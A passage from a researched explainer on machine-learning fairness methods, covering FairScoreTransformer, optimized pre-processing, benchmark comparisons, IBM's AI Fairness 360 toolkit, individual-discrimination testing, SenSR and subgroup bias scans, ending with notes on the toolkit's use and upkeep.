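A positive μ lowers the score, a negative μ raises it, and a μ of zero leaves it unchanged. With a score of 0.6 and a μ of 0.5, the square root is √(2.25 − 1.2) ≈ 1.025, and the new score is 1.5 − 1.025 ≈ 0.475. With a μ of −0.5, the same score becomes about 0.704.

If the method is given people's groups and constrains only average scores, everyone in a group has the same μ. The formula then preserves the ranking within each group, but two people from different groups with equal scores can end up on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off.

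The remaining task is to find μ, which depends on one number λ for each group:

μ(x) = Σ λ_d · ( p(d | x) / p(d) − 1 )

where the sum runs over the groups. The λs come from the dual problem, an equivalent optimization in which the unknowns are the penalties for violating each constraint. With two groups there are two unknowns, or four for equalized odds, however many features the data contain. Extra features matter only when the user trains the model that produces the original scores, and any standard model that predicts probabilities will do.

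If the decision-maker doesn't know someone's group, the formula uses p(d | x), the probability of belonging to each group given the other features. Optimized pre-processing, by contrast, needs D for every new applicant, which is one practical obstacle to using it. A law that forbids consulting a person's race might not allow a lender to estimate it, however.

The method can also be used for pre-processing. Each person appears twice in the new dataset, once with a positive outcome and weight r′, and once with a negative outcome and weight 1 − r′. The person whose new score is 0.475 would have weights of 0.475 and 0.525. Another organization can then train an ordinary model on the weighted data.

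The journal version, *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2021), adds proofs that, as the sample grows and the estimated probabilities approach the true ones, the edited scores come to satisfy the fairness constraints and to be the best scores that do.

### How FairScoreTransformer performed

Wei and colleagues compared the method with ten others on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a US survey of medical expenditure. Three of the ten were pre-processing methods, three were post-processing and four were in-processing. They split each dataset at random ten times, using 75% of the records for training.

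For the scores themselves, the post-processing form achieved trade-offs between fairness and accuracy at least as good as any competitor's, with one slight exception on the medical data. For yes-or-no decisions based on the scores, it usually came close to the best method but could not always reduce disparities as far as some rivals, especially on the Adult dataset. The German dataset was too small to support firm conclusions.

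The strongest competitor was an in-processing method called reductions, which had to train a model nearly 30 times on average. FairScoreTransformer needs one training run for post-processing and two for pre-processing. Its pre-processing form sometimes did worse than its post-processing form, probably because the newly trained model only approximates the edited scores.

Because of the computing problems, Wei and colleagues compared their method with optimized pre-processing in a separate test that used fewer features. They show results only for Adult because they could not get reasonable results on the other datasets. They conclude that this "limited comparison" suggests the older method is not competitive.

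Three of the inventors of optimized pre-processing ran the test, so the method's poor result was probably not due to unfamiliarity with it, though they were also promoting its replacement. The comparison measured only group fairness and predictive performance. It did not account for the method's limits on changes to individual records, which are one reason the method loses accuracy.

### Does editing features achieve anything?

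Wei and colleagues also argue that editing people's features in addition to their scores cannot improve the result by their measures, which depend only on the scores. The cross-entropy is calculated from the old and new scores, and the fairness constraints apply to average new scores within groups.

The argument is sound for those measures, but it leaves out distortion control. FairScoreTransformer does not limit how far one person's score may move, and the cross-entropy discourages large changes only on average. For example, with a μ of 5, a score of 0.6 would fall to 0.11.

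Such changes affect members of small groups more. When the method uses people's group membership and constrains average scores, the formula for μ makes μ average zero over the population. So if one of two groups makes up a tenth of the population, its μ is nine times as large as the other group's, with the opposite sign.

However, FairScoreTransformer never alters a person's age or criminal record, so anyone who objects to fictitious convictions in the data might well prefer it. One could presumably add a limit on individual score changes, but the simple formula above would then no longer give the solution.

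### Pre-processing against post-processing

The better results for FairScoreTransformer's post-processing form seem to conflict with a theoretical result in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*. Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash start from a finished classifier that sees a person's features but not their group, and they measure fairness by equalized odds. Depending on the person's group, a pre-processor may change the features before the classifier sees them, and a post-processor may change the classifier's yes-or-no answer.

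Khodadadian and colleagues prove that a pre-processor can imitate any post-processor if the classifier always accepts at least one kind of record and always rejects at least one other. To give someone a 70% chance of acceptance, the pre-processor replaces their features with those of an always-accepted record 70% of the time and with those of an always-rejected record otherwise.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, some pre-processor has both fewer errors and less discrimination than the most accurate post-processor. One sufficient condition, for a reasonably accurate classifier, is that some kind of minority applicant is more likely than not to be qualified but does not have the classifier's highest chance of acceptance. The pre-processor has an advantage because it uses all of a person's features, while the post-processor uses only the classifier's yes or no and the person's group.

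The proof does not contradict the experiments. FairScoreTransformer works with scores, which contain more information than yes-or-no answers, and its pre-processing form changes the training data, while the pre-processor in the proof does not affect training. The proof also replaces people's features with one of two fixed records, the kind of change that distortion control is meant to prevent.

### Independent benchmarks

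Independent tests that include optimized pre-processing by name are rare. One is FairPrep, a benchmark from *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), which applies four pre-processing methods to three datasets. The table shows the ratio between the two groups' rates of favorable outcomes in the data after each method:

| Dataset | Original | Optimized pre-processing | Reweighing | LFR | Disparate impact remover |
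|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.360 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.360 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.897 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.897 |

Optimized pre-processing raised the ratio above the 80% rule's threshold on Adult and COMPAS. German credit met the threshold before any processing. Reweighing brings the ratio to 1 by construction, and the disparate impact remover leaves the ratio unchanged because it changes only features.

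LFR's perfect result on German credit means little, because LFR gave every record a favorable outcome. On COMPAS, it reduced the overall rate of favorable outcomes from 53% to 3%. Optimized pre-processing kept this rate within about 1.3 percentage points of the original on all three datasets, as expected of a method that minimizes changes to the data.

FairPrep also measures consistency, the degree to which people with similar features have the same outcome. Optimized pre-processing lowered it slightly on Adult, from 0.719 to 0.700, and on German credit, from 0.661 to 0.644, but raised it on COMPAS, from 0.595 to 0.610. These results fit the view that distortion control does little to ensure that similar people are treated similarly. But a high score proves little, because LFR scored a perfect 1 on all three datasets, and on German credit it did so by giving everyone the same outcome.

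These figures describe datasets, not the decisions of models trained on them. The method's guarantee has the same limit, as an information sheet in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns potential users. The figures also depend on the set-up. Celis and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.96 in Adult data after optimized pre-processing, compared with FairPrep's 0.816.

Other recent comparisons leave the method out or make it hard to identify. *IFFair* (2025) includes a method called FairMap that learns the same kind of randomized mapping and may be the IBM method under another name. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests reweighing, the disparate impact remover and LFR on synthetic data generated under a privacy guarantee, but not optimized pre-processing. LFR usually achieved the lowest disparities of the three but consistently reduced usefulness, while reweighing narrowed gaps mainly in outcome rates and less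 in error rates. Plausible reasons for leaving optimized pre-processing out of such comparisons are its limit of about five features and the need to design a new distortion measure for every dataset.

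## Bias detection, individual fairness and the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, 2018 to 2026

IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in September 2018, with optimized pre-processing among its nine original algorithms. According to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, a team of 19 people in the United States and India built the toolkit as a summer project. Two of them, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Kush Varshney, had helped invent the 2017 method. Around the same time, IBM researchers were developing ways to find and correct unfair treatment of individuals, which optimized pre-processing does little to prevent. Only some of that work became part of the toolkit.

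### How the toolkit works

Every algorithm in AIF360 takes a dataset and returns a new one. The user marks the protected attributes, the historically advantaged group and the favorable outcome. A "fit" command then learns the correction, and "transform" or "predict" applies it. These commands follow the conventions of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, so a user can swap one algorithm for another by changing a few lines of code. Each new dataset also keeps a link to the previous version and a record of what changed it.

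*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes four pre-processing algorithms (reweighing, optimized pre-processing, LFR and the disparate impact remover), two in-processing algorithms and three post-processing algorithms. They say the algorithms come from eight published papers, but they cite a different paper for each of the nine.

The toolkit's tests cover 71 metrics, including sample-distortion metrics, which measure how far each person's record has moved from the original. Bellamy and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as an example of using such metrics to quantify individual fairness. But sample-distortion metrics, like distortion control, don't compare similar people with one another.

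Reweighing needs only the groups and outcomes, but users of optimized pre-processing must also supply categorized features, a distortion measure, and limits on distortion and discrimination. According to the toolkit's README, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, optimized pre-processing is also the only algorithm in AIF360 that requires CVXPY, a separate package for convex optimization.

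Calmon and colleagues report in their summary for a 2018 tutorial that predictions of a high income in the Adult experiment became more common mainly among well-educated older women and younger women with eight years of education.

### The toolkit's own benchmark

Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They split each dataset at random 25 times, using 50% of the records for training, 20% for choosing the cut-off score and 30% for testing. They chose the cut-off that gave the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on favorable cases and the accuracy on unfavorable cases. The results therefore concern yes-or-no decisions, unlike those of the 2017 experiments.

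On the Adult dataset, reweighing and optimized pre-processing made decisions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which changes borderline decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group, also made them much fairer but significantly reduced accuracy. Two post-processing methods that aim for equal error rates had little effect.

The two pre-processing methods improved the German Credit data least, possibly because the dataset has only 1,000 records. Results on COMPAS were mixed, but Bellamy and colleagues still consider reweighing and reject option classification good choices for that dataset. They do not mention optimized pre-processing, which is consistent with its weak result for race on COMPAS in a later test by Celis and colleagues.

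Fairness varied much more between random splits than accuracy did, so someone who tests a method on a single split could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

### Searching for individual discrimination

Group metrics can't show whether a model refused a particular applicant because of her gender. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding inputs where the decision changes when only the protected attributes change. Trying every input is impractical, since ten features with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. An earlier tool, THEMIS, tries random inputs and misses many cases.

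Agarwal and colleagues search more systematically:

1. They sort the training records into four clusters and take starting points from each in turn, so that the first tests cover different kinds of people.
2. For each test, they try every combination of protected attributes and keep the other features fixed. If the decision changes, they have found a case.
3. They use LIME, a tool that approximates a complex model in the neighborhood of one input, to build a small decision tree. The tree gives a list of conditions behind the decision, such as a low income and a short employment history, with a confidence level for each.
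4. After finding a case, they reverse one low-confidence condition, keep the others and solve for a new input that fits. A weak condition has little effect on the decision, so the new input is likely to reveal discrimination too.
5. They also reverse high-confidence conditions, which leads to parts of the model they have not yet tested.

They compared this search with THEMIS on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 tests each. On average, 30.3% of the new method's tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% for THEMIS. THEMIS did better only on a fraud detection dataset, where it found three cases and the new method found none.

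These percentages measure how efficiently the search finds failures and are only weak evidence of how common discrimination is. For gender in the German Credit data, one of two starting points revealed discrimination. The other 998 tests were all variations derived from that case, and 597 of them also revealed discrimination.

All the models in the comparison were logistic regressions. An auditor with access to such a model could check whether it gives gender any weight, so the search is more useful for models that are harder to inspect.

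A more basic limitation is that the definition does not cover proxies. The lender that decides by district alone would pass every test, because changing an applicant's race but not their address does not change the decision.

The README does not list this search among AIF360's algorithms or metrics. The "Agarwal et al., 2018" it cites is a different paper, on the reductions method. Work on the problem continued in *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader tool built by some of the same researchers. The tool generates tests of accuracy, fairness and robustness for text, tables and time series, and it found problems in industrial models.

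### Correcting the decisions most likely to be biased

Post-processing methods can bring two groups' approval rates closer together by changing the decisions about some people, and the effect on the rates doesn't depend on which people in each group are selected. Some methods select people at random, and reject option classification selects borderline cases. The method in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) selects people whom the model appears to treat worse because of their group.

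For each person in the disadvantaged group, they calculate a bias score:

b(x) = score(x, advantaged group) − score(x, disadvantaged group)

If a model scores a woman 0.45 and would score an otherwise identical man 0.55, the difference, b, is 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model rejects her but would approve him.

Lohia and colleagues calculate these scores on a validation sample. They then set a threshold for b so that correcting everyone above it would bring the ratio of the groups' approval rates to between 0.8 and 1.25. They train a second model, the detector, to recognize people above the threshold from their other features. When the detector flags a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, the applicant gets the decision they would have received in the advantaged group. All other decisions stay the same.

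The detector saves money when a company pays for each prediction, because calculating b directly may take several predictions per person if there are many protected attributes. The procedure also does not require anyone's true outcome, so a company that bought a finished model could use it.

Lohia and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with two protected attributes each and 25 random splits. With logistic regression as the original model, the detector's balanced accuracy was above 85% in all six tasks. The method reduced individual bias the most on German Credit and COMPAS and came closest to preserving the original model's accuracy. Reject option classification reduced individual bias more on Adult but lost some accuracy, and it brought group rates closer together in five of the six tasks.

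The method cannot correct discrimination through proxies. If the model does not use the protected attribute, every bias score is zero, so the method changes nothing, however unequal the approval rates are.

Four of the paper's six authors had helped build AIF360, and they used its versions of the rival methods in their tests, but the README does not list their own method. *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021) presents a related algorithm that starts with the people who face the most unfairness. The algorithm is faster than earlier work and changes fewer decisions. The README also omits this algorithm and FairScoreTransformer, the successor to optimized pre-processing.

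### Training with a learned measure of similarity

Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness covers more than changes to a protected attribute, but it requires a measure of how similar two people are. Mikhail Yurochkin of IBM and Amanda Bower and Yuekai Sun of the University of Michigan learn that measure from data in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019). Their method is called SenSR.

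For the Adult data, they first train a logistic regression to predict gender from the other features. Its weights define a direction in the data along which men and women tend to differ. The similarity measure ignores differences in that direction, as well as differences in gender and race themselves:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖ P(x₁ − x₂) ‖

P removes the sensitive directions from the difference between two people. If two people differ only in ways that the regression associates with gender, the distance between them is zero and the model should treat them alike. SenSR can therefore address proxies, which the two methods above cannot.

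Training then becomes a contest between the model and an imaginary auditor:

minimize over models h the maximum, over datasets Q with W(Q, data) ≤ ε, of the average loss of h on Q

W is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average d² needed to turn one dataset into another, where d is the distance a person moves from x₁ to x₂. The auditor may not change anyone's outcome. Moving people along the sensitive directions adds nothing to W, so the auditor can change those features without limit to make the model fail.

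The software repeats three steps on small batches of records. For each person x with outcome y, it searches for the altered version x* that maximizes loss(x*, y) − λ·d²(x, x*). If the altered versions have moved further on average than the limit set by ε, it raises the penalty λ; otherwise, it lowers λ. It then adjusts the model to perform better on the altered versions.

Yurochkin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure yields an individually fair model if an accurate one exists. But part of the error in their bound comes from mistakes in the similarity measure, and reducing that part requires a better measure, not just more data. The auditor's limit applies to the average over all people, so the method could miss a serious violation that affects very few of them.

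The first SenSR experiment used a model that classifies words as positive or negative. An ordinary neural network rated typical white names far more positively than typical African-American names, with a gap of 7.01 on the model's internal scale. SenSR reduced the gap to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 95% to 94%. SenSR had learned the sensitive directions from a list of 11,000 baby names, which included only 32 of the 94 test names.

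When Yurochkin and colleagues instead supplied the 94 test names directly, the gap fell further, to 0.11. However, this version generalized less well to a comparison unrelated to names. "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed in sentiment by 1.11, compared with 0.23 for the version that learned from baby names.

On Adult, they made copies of each person's record that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife, or only in gender and race. They then measured how often all the copies received the same prediction:

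| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Consistent for husband and wife | Consistent across gender and race | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 |
| Removing sensitive directions first | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 |

The gender gap is the typical difference between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies each income class. Adversarial debiasing, one of AIF360's original algorithms, halved this gap but made predictions less consistent than the ordinary network's, which shows that improving group fairness can make individual fairness worse. SenSR improved both kinds of fairness but lost four percentage points of accuracy.

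SenSR is implemented mainly in inFairness, an IBM library for training, auditing and post-processing models for individual fairness. IBM's documentation also lists SenSeI, a successor to SenSR, among the library's algorithms. AIF360 includes a SenSR class, which runs the inFairness version according to the AIF360 documentation. IBM first released inFairness in June 2022, and the latest release listed in piwheels' *inFairness* dates from April 2023.

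### Scanning for mispredicted subgroups

Most of AIF360's metrics require the user to specify which groups to compare. A bias scan, which Zhe Zhang and Daniel Neill proposed in 2016, instead searches for subgroups, such as young men with a misdemeanor charge, whose outcomes differ most from a model's predictions.

For a subgroup S with predicted probabilities pᵢ and actual outcomes yᵢ (1 or 0), the scan calculates

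F(S) = max over q of Σ [ yᵢ · log q − log(1 − pᵢ + q·pᵢ) ]

The number q multiplies everyone's predicted odds. If the predictions are right on average, the best q is close to 1 and F is close to zero. Suppose a model gives each of 100 people a 30% risk of re-offending and 45 of them do re-offend. The best q is then about 1.9 and F is about 5. With the same rates among 20 people, F is only about 1, so gaps that could be chance score lower.

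Checking every subgroup would take too long because their number grows exponentially. The scan instead refines a subgroup one attribute at a time. It ranks the attribute's values by how badly the model mispredicts people who have them, then compares only the top value, the top two, the top three and so on. It repeats this for the other attributes until the score stops rising, and reruns the search from several random starting points to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

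The scan can find combinations that nobody thought to check. But it treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so a model that accurately predicts biased arrest records will pass.

AIF360 added the scan in version 0.5.0, in September 2022. SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.5.0 Release Notes* (2022) credit a contributor with the username Viktour19. Version 0.6.1 added FACTS, another tool for finding bias against subgroups, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*.

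### How practitioners use the toolkit

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed eleven practitioners as they first used AIF360 and Fairlearn, a rival toolkit that began at Microsoft. The practitioners built a model to decide which Portuguese school students needed tutoring, then explored both toolkits while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section.

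Nine of the eleven practitioners treated sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies, the mistake Calmon and colleagues had warned about in 2017.

The toolkits also influenced how people defined the problem. Seven practitioners had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five switched to predicting a category because both toolkits supported that better. Most copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature implied. In the survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

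The sample was small, and the interviews' time limit may have encouraged copying. Still, copying would be particularly risky with optimized pre-processing, because someone who copied the distortion costs from an example would also be copying another person's judgment about which changes to a record are acceptable.

### Governance and upkeep

IBM donated AIF360 to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation, which accepted it as an incubation project in September 2020. The foundation promised vendor-neutral, open governance (LF AI, 2020). People outside IBM have contributed since the start, and the README now lists 15 entries under bias mitigation algorithms. However, Samuel Hoffman of the original IBM team made about 45% of the code changes recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*.

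Development of AI Fairness 360 has slowed. Version 0.6.1 came out on April 8, 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360*, and was still the latest release on PyPI, the main Python package index, in May 2026. Developers made only two code changes in roughly the year to mid-2025. One record dates the last upload to the repository to December 2024, but Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* lists a later one on November 13, 2025, along with 210 open issues.

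The toolkit still had about 21,600 downloads a month in 2025, although automated systems may account for some of them. Its README lists support for Python versions only up to 3.11, which was released in 2022.
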